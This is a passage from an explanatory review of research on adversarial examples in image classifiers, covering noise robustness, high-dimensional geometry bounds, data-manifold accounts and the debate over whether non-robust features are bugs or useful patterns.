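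Ford and colleagues compared five networks with the bound by running 200 steps of PGD from each of 1,000 noisy copies of every test image. For all five, the median distance to an error was close to the maximum that the bound allows. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased this distance mainly by reducing errors on noisy images. PGD can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be somewhat shorter.

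### Noise as a test of defences

If the two kinds of error are linked in this way, a defence that moves the boundary away from photographs should also reduce errors in noise. Ford and colleagues checked several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression, denoising and random resizing, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Other researchers had already shown that these defences only kept attacks from getting a useful gradient. The noise test is much easier to run than a strong attack, and it would have exposed the problem early.

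Conversely, training on noisy images moderately improved adversarial robustness, but it fell far short of eliminating errors on noisy images. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise at σ = 0.15 got 99.9% of its noisy training images right but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

Results for other types of corruption were mixed. A benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. The table shows the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks, averaged over the five levels except where stated.

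| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on noise (σ up to 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Contrast, most severe level only | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% |
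| Average over the benchmark | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Both treatments raised average accuracy by about five points, but both substantially lowered accuracy on fog and contrast. At the most severe contrast level, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%. The formula and the inequality cover only random noise around an image. Fog and low contrast alter all the pixels in a coordinated way, so neither result predicts how a network will handle them.

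Ford and colleagues also found a small change that fooled a network without being designed to. An ImageNet network trained with noise correctly classified 57% of pictures with the most severe Gaussian noise when the researchers added the noise themselves, but only 10% of the benchmark's published copies, which are compressed JPEG files. People can hardly see the effect of the compression, yet the network's answer for one picture changed from "space shuttle" with 99% confidence to "submarine" with 52%.

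### The exception of handwritten digits

Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST classifier is an exception to the pattern. It resists small perturbations, but Ford and colleagues found that it was less accurate on noisy images than an ordinary classifier. With Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary one. When they turned random pixels black, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4%.

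The robust classifier seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white. Rounding removes a slight change to a black pixel, but stronger noise pushes some pixels past the threshold. If the threshold is halfway between black and white, noise at σ = 0.3 pushes about 5% of black pixels past it. Rounding is sharply non-linear, so the half-space picture fails. A classifier can therefore be robust to small perturbations without being robust to noise, at least on digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white.

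### Proofs from high-dimensional geometry

The isoperimetric inequality is an example of concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that isn't extremely small. Several groups have used this to prove that adversarial examples must exist.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a simple dataset with two classes. One class is the points on a sphere of radius 1, and the other is the points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. They proved that for any model that misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

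In 500 dimensions, a ReLU network made no errors on 20 million random test points. PGD still found errors on the inner sphere, an average of 0.18 from random points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Networks of three designs all had errors about as far away as the theorem allows for their error rates, so the design made little difference.

But geometry didn't force the networks to make errors. A network with quadratic units, which suit this task, separated the spheres perfectly after training on 50 million points and had no adversarial examples. After training on a million points, it still had adversarial examples, even though its estimated error rate was far below one in a billion.

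The spheres are also a special case because they look the same in every direction, whereas real images vary much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues examined how much this matters by constructing a hypothetical error set for MNIST, a half-space along the direction in which the digits vary most. It contained 1% of the digits, yet the average distance to it was about 6.6. For a real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3, so its errors were about five times closer than its error rate required. A half-space along a direction of low variance contained only 0.01% of the digits, but the average distance to it was 0.084. This fits Tanay and Griffin's argument about tilted boundaries.

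### Random networks and larger images

Other theorems make assumptions about the network instead of the data. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the earlier results on random networks to convolutional ones, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. They proved that for a two-class network with random weights, one gradient step changes the answer with at least 95% probability. For typical inputs, the step's length is on the order of ‖x‖/√n, which is about the size of a single input value and essentially as short as possible.

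A simplified version of the proof, which follows the gradient continuously, combines three facts that hold with high probability:

1. The network's output at x is at most a in size, and its sign gives the class.
2. The gradient at x has a length of at least C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length stays above 2C/3.

Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C therefore changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3. This is more than a, so the sign flips. The third fact is a proven version of the near-linearity measured earlier.

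The theorem requires a fixed number of layers that don't widen too quickly and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) had already covered ReLU networks by applying an isoperimetric inequality to rotations of the input. That proof gives a weaker bound on the distance and no method for finding the adversarial example. Neither result shows that a nearby boundary must remain after training.

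Theorems that cover any kind of trained classifier need assumptions about the data, and real images may violate them. A theorem by Shafahi and colleagues requires each class to be spread widely over the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this assumption on the three image collections from their experiments on input size. They fitted a box around each class and expressed its volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of input values. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, so each class fills an extremely small part of the space. These estimates are rough, because most of the images were flipped, rotated or otherwise altered copies. But with values this large, the theorem's lower limit on the probability of an adversarial example falls below zero, so the theorem does not guarantee that any exist.

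Even without that guarantee, the attacks described earlier needed smaller changes per pixel on larger versions of the same pictures. The total change, measured in L2 distance, still grew because larger images have more input values, so their nearest errors were not closer. For the most robust networks, the total change grew by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.7 from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, while the number of input values grew by a factor of 39.

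### A flaw or a fact of geometry?

The isoperimetric inequality applies to every imperfect classifier, so it can't show that neural networks are defective. It would apply even to a person whose judgements were fixed. If noise were strong enough for that person to misread 1% of the noisy copies of a picture, most of the copies would lie close to ones the person misreads. Networks reach that error rate with less noise than people do. The inequality explains why a network that mislabels 1% of noisy cat images has errors nearby, but not why it mislabels images that people recognise easily. Its error rate on those images depends on the model and its training, and can reasonably be called a flaw.

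Ordinary errors may also be only part of the explanation. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a classifier's avoidable error under attack is comparable to the sum of its ordinary avoidable error and a separate "boundary susceptibility". In the worst case, attacks cause some additional error even if the data distribution is known exactly, and reducing the susceptibility can lower ordinary accuracy. It is still unknown whether this second term explains why neural networks are so sensitive in particular directions.

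Salvatore and colleagues agree that high dimension causes the vulnerability, but they mean the dimension of the region that a network assigns to each class. Starting from random static, they adjusted images until a network was 90% confident in a chosen class, then estimated how many directions these images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. For the most robust networks, the number was about 250. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy tended to rise as this number fell.

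The number isn't a fully independent measure of vulnerability. If a network needs only a slight change to classify static as a cat, the images it classifies as cats will be almost as varied as the original static. Even so, these networks all take 3,072 colour values as input, and different training can reduce the measured property by more than 90%, so it can't be a fixed consequence of input size.

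## Do adversarial examples lie outside the region that natural data occupy?

Photographs make up a tiny part of the space of possible images. Setting each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image at random would almost certainly produce static. Researchers therefore often assume that natural data lie on or near a data manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, like a crumpled sheet of paper in a room. A photograph of a cat moves along this surface if the cat turns its head or the light fades, but almost any arbitrary change to its colour values takes it off.

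If adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, the view that they expose the same flaw as out-of-distribution inputs is right in a fairly literal sense. Most of the examples that standard attacks find probably do lie slightly off it. But attacks can also find errors on the manifold, and an input slightly off it is very different from an unrelated image, such as a picture of a fish.

### Directions that training leaves unchecked

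Suppose that one colour value is zero in every training image. In a linear classifier, the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is proportional to the input value that the weight multiplies, so the gradient for this value's weight is always zero. Training therefore leaves the weight at its random initial value. The weight has no effect on ordinary images, so no test on them will reveal a problem. But an attacker who changes the zero can use the weight to shift the classifier's score.

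The same thing happens in every direction perpendicular to a flat manifold, even if no single colour value is constant. Real photographs vary at least a little in almost every direction, so in practice training does constrain a network in these directions, but only weakly.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell developed this idea into a geometric argument in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018). They model each class as a k-dimensional manifold in a d-dimensional input space, with codimension d − k. To resist every perturbation of length at most ε, a classifier must be right everywhere within ε of the manifold. This surrounding region, or tube, has d dimensions no matter how few the manifold has.

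Adversarial training only covers balls of radius ε around the training images. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that the balls' share of the tube's volume is at most

[π^(k/2) · Γ((d−k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1)] · ε^k · |X| / vol(M),

where |X| is the number of training images, vol(M) is the k-dimensional volume of the manifold, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For a fixed number of images, this share approaches zero as the codimension grows. In high dimensions, nearly all of the tube's volume lies close to its outer edge, and a ball reaches that edge only directly above its own training image. A point at the edge but slightly to one side is outside the ball.

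One of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's test datasets consists of two parallel squares with sides of length 20, one for each class, set 2 apart. Balls of radius 1 around the 450 training points cover both squares completely. In 502 dimensions, though, the formula shows that the balls fill at most 0.7% of the tube. When they adversarially trained networks on these points with a budget of 1, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell still found adversarial examples within that budget. As the codimension rose, the examples got closer to the data. Using 6,498 training points helped but didn't solve the problem.

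A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, was perfectly robust with only 450 training points, because moving an input straight off a square doesn't change which training point is closest. So high codimension gives an attacker many directions to try, but whether they work depends on how the classifier behaves off the manifold.

In another test, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell measured the direction of FGSM perturbations for networks that had to separate two circles. In codimension 1, 88% of the perturbations were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle, compared with about 11% of random directions. In codimension 500, 93% were, but almost every random direction in such a large space is also within 10 degrees of perpendicular, so the 93% figure isn't evidence that FGSM perturbations are perpendicular more often than chance would predict.

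### The dimpled manifold model

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes an account of how training brings the decision boundary so close to the data. We can picture the manifold as a horizontal sheet in a room, with photographs of cats and dogs scattered across it. In this model, the boundary settles almost flat along the sheet, although we might expect it to cut through the sheet like a wall between the two groups.

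Training first pulls the boundary close to the sheet in a fast "clinging" phase, then bends it slightly below the cats and slightly above the dogs in a slower "dimpling" phase. If the scores change steeply in the vertical direction, very shallow dimples are enough to put each photograph on the correct side. Shallow dimples make training easier but leave every photograph close to the boundary.

An attacker only has to push the cat photograph down through the bottom of its dimple. The network classifies the huge region below as "dog", although hardly anything there looks like a dog. This would explain why adversarial perturbations usually look like noise rather than parts of a dog. In this model, adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples.

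In simulations with data on a line or a flat square, the boundary evolved this way. For CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues could only track the average distance from test images to the boundary. It fell during the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated, which fits the model but doesn't show the boundary's shape.

Shamir and colleagues also tested whether perturbations of real images point off the manifold. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from it. Small changes to the code shift the reconstruction slightly along the estimated manifold. They then split each PGD perturbation into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. They also ran attacks that could move only along the manifold or only perpendicular to it.

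| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the image space | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Dimensions of the estimated manifold | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Length of the perturbation divided by the length of its part along the manifold | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| The same ratio for a random direction | 7 | 4.89 | 6.48 |
| Share of the change in scores due to the part along the manifold | 8% | 4% | 2% |
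| Distance needed along the manifold, relative to an unrestricted attack | 364% | 623% | 570% |
| Distance needed off the manifold, relative to an unrestricted attack | 103% | 101% | 102% |

Attacks were almost as effective without the part of the perturbation that lay along the manifold, whereas attacks restricted to the manifold had to move the input about four to six times as far. The perturbations in these restricted attacks were often meaningful, such as one that shortened the wings of an aeroplane and coloured it like a bird.

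But a random direction is also mostly perpendicular to the manifold, because the manifold has so few dimensions. On MNIST and ImageNet, the perturbations were less perpendicular than random directions, and on CIFAR-10 they were only slightly more perpendicular. The results support the codimension argument that there are far more directions off the manifold than along it. They don't show the special sensitivity to perpendicular changes proposed in the dimpled manifold model.

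The estimate of the manifold is also rough. Shamir and colleagues report that the reconstructed CIFAR-10 photographs were 7.88 away from the originals on average, while the adversarial examples were only about 0.3 away.

### A dataset with a known manifold

Kindermans and Staats avoided this problem in *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) by generating their own images. Each image in their Squiggles dataset shows a curve on a 60-by-60-pixel grid, and the classifier must decide whether the curve crosses itself. A formula turns 1,200 numbers into the curve, so the manifold is exactly the set of images the formula can produce. A program can also compute the correct label for each image. An attack that changes the 1,200 numbers stays on the manifold, while one that changes the pixels almost always leaves it.

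The table gives the accuracy of a network trained on about 66 million images, none of them repeated, and of a second network trained with Gaussian noise on the pixels.

| Training | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 98.75% |
| Ordinary | On the pixels, L2 budget of 0.15 | 12.86% |
| Ordinary | Along the manifold, most damaging of nine sizes | 94.8% |
| With noise (σ = 0.08) | On the pixels, L2 budget of 0.15 | 92.84% |

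Confining the attack to the manifold eliminated more than 90% of the errors. The two kinds of attack measure distance in different units, so we can't match their budgets exactly, but larger steps along the manifold didn't cause more errors. They often changed the correct label or made the curve easier to classify.

The remaining errors were also more understandable, since many involved curves that barely crossed themselves or barely avoided it. To measure this, Kindermans and Staats estimated how far each image was from one with a different correct label. Among the network's ordinary test errors, 53% were within the smallest distance they tried, compared with 6% of all images. Errors from attacks along the manifold were also closer than typical images, but not as close as the ordinary errors. Attacks on the pixels caused errors on both easy and difficult curves.

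Kindermans and Staats interpreted the noise training as thickening the manifold until it included the adversarial images. Noise with σ = 0.08 typically moves an image by 4.8, far more than the attack's 0.15. But the formula from Ford and colleagues gives the same result without involving a manifold. If a network mislabels 1% of noisy images at σ = 0.08, the formula puts its nearest errors about 0.19 away, just outside the attack's budget. The noise experiment is therefore consistent with both explanations, and the attack along the manifold is more direct evidence.

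Kindermans and Staats doubted that noise training would work as well for photographs, and it had helped much less in Ford and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10. Even on squiggles, it worked less well when they were larger. At 120 by 120 pixels, with the attack's budget doubled to allow the same change per pixel, the noise-trained network's accuracy was 88.52%. The task also required a lot of data. With 32,758 training images instead of 66 million, accuracy without any attack was only 89.35%.

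### Errors on the manifold

An attack can also fool a network without leaving the data manifold. In the experiment with two concentric spheres, Gilmer and colleagues returned each point to its sphere after every step of the attack, so all the errors they found were on the manifold.

Their network with quadratic units shows how such errors can arise. It computes a weighted sum of 500 squared coordinates and classifies every point correctly only if each weight falls within a certain range. After training on a million points, most of the weights were outside that range, but their effects cancelled out for almost every random point. The attack searched for the rare points where the effects did not cancel out.

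Adversarial examples on the data manifold probably require a manifold with many dimensions. A sphere in 500 dimensions is a 499-dimensional manifold. When Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network on spheres in fewer than 100 dimensions, their attack found no errors. Photographs of cats probably vary in far fewer than 499 directions, so the spheres may be a poor model for them.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) looked for on-manifold errors in more realistic images, using generative models to approximate the manifold. According to Kindermans and Staats, the study also included the same test on synthetic data with a known manifold, and most ordinary adversarial examples lay off that manifold. There were also errors on the manifold, but networks that generalised better also tended to resist attacks along it. This suggests that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary test errors that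 an attack finds more efficiently than random testing does.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, argued that attacks along the manifold are more powerful than ordinary ones. In one version of the attack, they encoded a photograph with a generative model, ran PGD on the code and turned the result back into a picture. They tested this attack on networks with three kinds of training. The table gives the share of pictures each network still classified correctly.

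| Dataset | Training | PGD on the pixels | PGD on the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | Against pixel attacks | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| MNIST | Against code attacks | 2.11% | 96.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Against pixel attacks | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | Against code attacks | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.26% |
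| ImageNet | Against pixel attacks | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| ImageNet | Against code attacks | 0.03% | 27.53% |

For ordinary networks, the attack on the code was stronger only on CIFAR-10. This attack limits how much the code can change but not how much the picture can, so the picture may change a lot. The results for networks trained against one of the attacks are more informative. That training gave almost no protection against the other attack, so a network can learn to resist small changes off the manifold and still make many errors along it.

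Xiao and colleagues also tried an attack that limits the change to the picture itself. They found the 500 directions in which the training images of a class vary most, and the 500 in which they vary least. An attack in the high-variance directions lowered an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 12%, while one in the low-variance directions lowered it to 22%. The high-variance directions are only a loose substitute for the manifold, because a flat 500-dimensional space contains many images that aren't photographs. Still, the result is evidence against the view that networks are vulnerable only in directions where photographs hardly vary.

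### When the classes overlap

A network can be sensitive in low-variance directions because training never corrected its initial weights there. In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024), Haldar, Xing and colleagues argued that the network may also need those directions to tell the classes apart. They call high-variance features "on-manifold" and low-variance features "off-manifold".

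In their example, a classifier separates birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and is enough to classify most of the animals. But some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird, so the classifier needs a second feature, the presence of a beak, to get every animal right. This second feature varies much less in the data than wing length does.

Gradient descent learns to use such features slowly. Its steps have to be small enough for the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, which is the high-variance one, and steps that small make slow progress in the low-variance direction. Haldar and colleagues proved, for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, that the number of steps needed in the low-variance direction grows with (σ₁/σ₂)², where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the high-variance and low-variance features. If the second feature varies a tenth as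 much as the first, learning to use it properly takes about 100 times as many steps. The classifier can reach nearly perfect accuracy long before that, while its boundary still passes very close to many of the animals.

If this is right, ordinary training without adversarial examples should eventually make networks robust. Haldar and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network for 4,000 passes through the data, and its accuracy under PGD attack at 8/255 rose to about 60%. Ordinary networks usually score close to 0%, and Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network scored 45.8%. Networks did not improve in this way if they used batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations using the statistics of each training batch.

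The 60% figure needs a stronger test because the main experiments used only PGD. In Croce and Hein's tests, PGD stalled when networks were extremely confident, and very long training can produce that confidence. Running AutoAttack, or dividing the network's scores by a constant before running PGD, would show how much of the improvement is real.

### Static is off the manifold, but a fish is not

The manifold accounts group unfamiliar inputs awkwardly. Static lies far from the manifold of natural images and the adversarial cat lies just off it, but a photograph of a fish lies on it. If we defined the manifold more narrowly, as photographs of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the fish would be outside too. But it would still be far from the original cat photograph, in directions in which natural photographs vary a lot, while the adversarial cat is very close to the original and differs from it mostly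 in directions in which natural photographs vary little.

A network could therefore handle one of these inputs well and the other badly. On this evidence, the identity reading holds only in the sense that most adversarial examples are slightly unnatural images, which doesn't mean they resemble pictures of unseen classes.

### How much of image space does a network call "cat"?

Salvatore and colleagues started from the network instead of the photographs. They call the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class its "perceptual manifold" for that class. In symbols, it is

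{x ∈ [0,1]^D : p(c | x) > p₀},

where D is the number of colour values, p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to class c, and the threshold p₀ is usually 0.9. To collect examples from this set, they ran a search like PGD from images of static, with each colour value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The search had no perturbation budget and stopped as soon as the network's confidence passed the threshold.

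They repeated this up to a million times per class and estimated the dimension of the resulting images in two ways. The first, the participation ratio, measures how many directions the images spread out in. It equals (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ², where λⱼ is the variance along the j-th principal direction. Images that vary equally in five directions and not at all in the others have a participation ratio of 5. The measure can overstate the dimension of a curved manifold, since a one-dimensional curve can wind through many directions.

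The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates the dimension of the image data from local distances. For each image, it divides the distance to the second-closest sample by the distance to the closest. On a manifold with d dimensions, the probability that this ratio is at most μ is 1 − μ^(−d). Half the ratios are therefore below 2^(1/d), which is about 1.07 in 10 dimensions but only 1.0014 in 500. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with d, so the method gives only a lower bound when d is large.

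| Images | Colour values | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | at least 412 |
| Photographs of one type of scene | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 |
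| CLIP, descriptions of scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between networks and photographs "exponential misalignment". They use this gap to explain both adversarial examples and meaningless inputs, but their explanation doesn't directly address photographs of unseen classes.

CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions, has no fixed list of classes. It turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. Salvatore and colleagues adjusted static until its similarity to a description such as "a photo of a bedroom" reached 0.6. They got about the same dimension when they replaced the description with a string of random letters.

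No photographs match the random letters, so the high dimension can't come from the variety of real bedrooms. Apparently an attacker can alter static to raise its CLIP score with almost any text. The threshold of 0.6 is also extreme, because ordinary photographs score only about 0.3 with short descriptions and static scores about 0.25. The set therefore excludes typical photographs of bedrooms, which are the images CLIP would match with "bedroom" in normal use.

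### From dimension to distance

To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues analysed a simplified case in which the perceptual manifold is an ellipsoid with d dimensions at a random position. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. In each of these, the image and the ellipsoid's centre are two independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and their expected squared difference is 1/6. The second term is the remaining distance within the ellipsoid's own directions, if the image lies beyond its surface.

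For CIFAR-10 images, the L2 distance falls from about 22 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions to about 7 for one with all 3,072 (squared distances of about 500 and 50). But changing every colour value by the full budget of 8/255 moves an image by only 1.74. The simplified case therefore reproduces the trend but doesn't explain why adversarial examples are as close as they are.

In the 18 real CIFAR-10 networks, too, the search tended to move static farther before it reached a class when the network's participation ratio was lower. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance test for the "truck" class, but started from photographs of other classes instead of static. The distances were slightly shorter and closely followed the same pattern. As with CIFAR-10, the more robust of several ImageNet networks tended to have lower participation ratios.

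### Is the dimension a cause of the vulnerability?

The estimated dimensions of 10 and 3,060 describe how widely two collections of samples spread out, and one of the collections contains only clean photographs. In the strict mathematical sense, any non-empty perceptual manifold has all 3,072 dimensions, even for the most robust networks. This is because a network's probabilities change continuously with its input, so if it is more than 90% confident about an image, it is also more than 90% confident about every image close enough to it. The set of images that people would call cats also has all 3,072 dimensions, because a picture of a cat with a little noise added still shows a cat.

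The starting point of the search may account for much of the figure for ordinary networks. A million images of uniform static, with no network involved, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. The measured value is 3,060, which suggests that the search barely had to change the static. The figure therefore isn't a fully independent measure of the network's vulnerability.

In robust networks, the search goes much farther and may miss large parts of the set. A search starting from photographs might find images with a different dimension. Salvatore and colleagues checked how far such a search had to go, but not the dimension of the images it reached.

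The 90% threshold also affects the comparison between networks. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident about photographs they classify correctly, but robust ones are only 60% to 70% confident, so for a robust network the threshold excludes typical photographs of the class. This stricter requirement could account for part of the drop in dimension. Repeating the measurement with a threshold matched to each network's usual confidence would help show how much.

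Robust accuracy can also improve a lot while the dimension stays high. One network with a robust accuracy of 43.21% had participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, the latter almost as high as an ordinary network's. In the most robust networks, the ratio for some classes fell to around 100, and a few of the samples looked like recognisable animals. Yet the main directions in which robust networks' samples varied matched those of natural photographs only slightly better than chance, so a perceptual manifold can evidently be smaller without following the photographs closely.

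Finally, a correlation across 18 networks can't show which property causes the other. Adversarial training might make networks robust by shrinking these sets, or the sets might shrink because the networks become harder to fool. The networks also differ in their design and training data, and none was trained specifically to reduce the sets' dimension. A more direct test would train networks to reduce it without using adversarial examples, then measure whether robust accuracy improves.

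## Are adversarial examples caused by useful patterns in ordinary data instead?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that networks are vulnerable because they learn patterns that predict the labels of ordinary photographs but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. The cause would then lie within the training distribution, and adversarial examples might have little to do with unfamiliar inputs. Explanations based on linearity or the data manifold, by contrast, mostly treat an adversarial example as an error in a region where training gave the model little guidance. Experiments support much of the 2019 account. But it doesn't rule out a common cause for adversarial and out-of-distribution failures, because relying on such patterns can also make a model fail when the data change.

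### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal looks. Suppose the label y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and f has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted change δ to each image:

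E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse the correlation.

A pattern can be both reliable and fragile. Suppose each of the 3,072 colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1, tends to be 0.01 above average in cat photographs and 0.01 below average in dog photographs, with independent random variation of 0.2. One value gives the right answer only 52% of the time, but the average of all 3,072 is right 99.7% of the time. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, can lower them all by three times the original signal. The average then classifies almost every cat as a dog. Small changes add up, as in the linear account, but the classifier's weights reflect a real difference between cats and dogs.

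Ordinary training optimizes a network only to predict labels, so it does not favor ears over a faint pattern that also predicts the label. Different networks would tend to learn the same patterns, which would explain why an adversarial example made for one network often works on another. Adversarial training makes networks rely less on these patterns, which would explain why it lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

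### Learning from images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training a network on nothing but adversarial examples:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by taking the next class on the list. In the next-class version, every cat gets the target "deer".
3. Use PGD to alter the image slightly so that the classifier assigns it the target class. The L2 budget was 0.5, or a little over 2 of the 255 colour steps per value if the change is spread evenly.
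4. Label the altered image with its target class. To a person, the training set now contains cats labelled "deer".
5. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The table gives the new networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad groups of animals.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
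|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Adversarial examples, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Adversarial examples, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The 43.7% accuracy is well above the 10% that guessing would give on CIFAR-10. In the next-class version, a network that learned to recognise the visible animals would label every real cat a deer and score close to 0%. A network that labels real deer correctly must have learned something about deer from the perturbations that PGD added to pictures of cats.

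This is hard to explain if adversarial examples are merely errors on unfamiliar inputs. If PGD had exploited a direction in which training never corrected the first network's initial weights, the new network would have learned to associate that direction with "deer", but this would not have helped it recognize real deer in photographs. The same team made this argument when replying to critics in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), contrasting a world in which adversarial examples are bugs with one in which they come from useful features.

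The result is compatible with Shamir and colleagues' finding that adversarial perturbations work mainly through their component off the data manifold. A direction in which photographs vary little can still help to separate the classes, as the beak does in Haldar and colleagues' example of birds and insects. A perturbation can therefore be almost entirely off the estimated manifold and still carry information about deer.

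Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network gave nearly the same output for both. Ordinary training on the adjusted images produced a network with 85.4% accuracy on unaltered test images and 21.9% under a PGD attack with an L2 budget of 0.5. Accuracy under the same attack was 0% after ordinary training on the original images and 70.9% after adversarial training. Changing the data alone can evidently provide some robustness, though much less than adversarial training does.

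### What does the new network learn?

The journal Distill invited comments on the paper. In *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report that two initially sceptical researchers, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, independently reproduced the experiment with mislabelled images. The commenters disagreed about how to interpret the results.

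Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations also contained faint traces of robust features. When the labels are random, the visible animals give no useful information, so the network could learn from even a faint trace. A linear classifier restricted to robust features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the random-target images, but only 6.8%, worse than guessing, after training on the next-class images. The 43.7% result from the next-class images is therefore better evidence for useful non-robust features than the 63.3% result from the random-target images.

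In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even when they haven't been perturbed. He briefly trained a network to 63.1% accuracy, relabelled the training images with its predictions, and kept only the 18,768 it had got wrong. A new network trained on these images with those wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. He argued that such experiments are a form of distillation, in which a new model uses an old model's answers to recover what the old model learned.

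Engstrom and colleagues replied that this kind of distillation still requires useful features. If the first network labels pictures with green backgrounds "frog", the new one learns to associate green with frogs, which helps on real photographs because many frogs sit among green leaves. The new network would learn nothing useful if the first network's errors came from meaningless patterns.

Another of Wallace's tests used out-of-distribution inputs. He had a digit classifier label pictures of clothing, then trained a new network on only those pictures and labels. The new network recognised 91% of real handwritten digits. The labels were meaningless as descriptions of clothing, but the classifier must have based them on patterns that also distinguish digits. A network's errors on out-of-distribution inputs can therefore reveal what it learned from its training data, much as its errors on adversarial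 examples can.

### Some adversarial examples are just bugs

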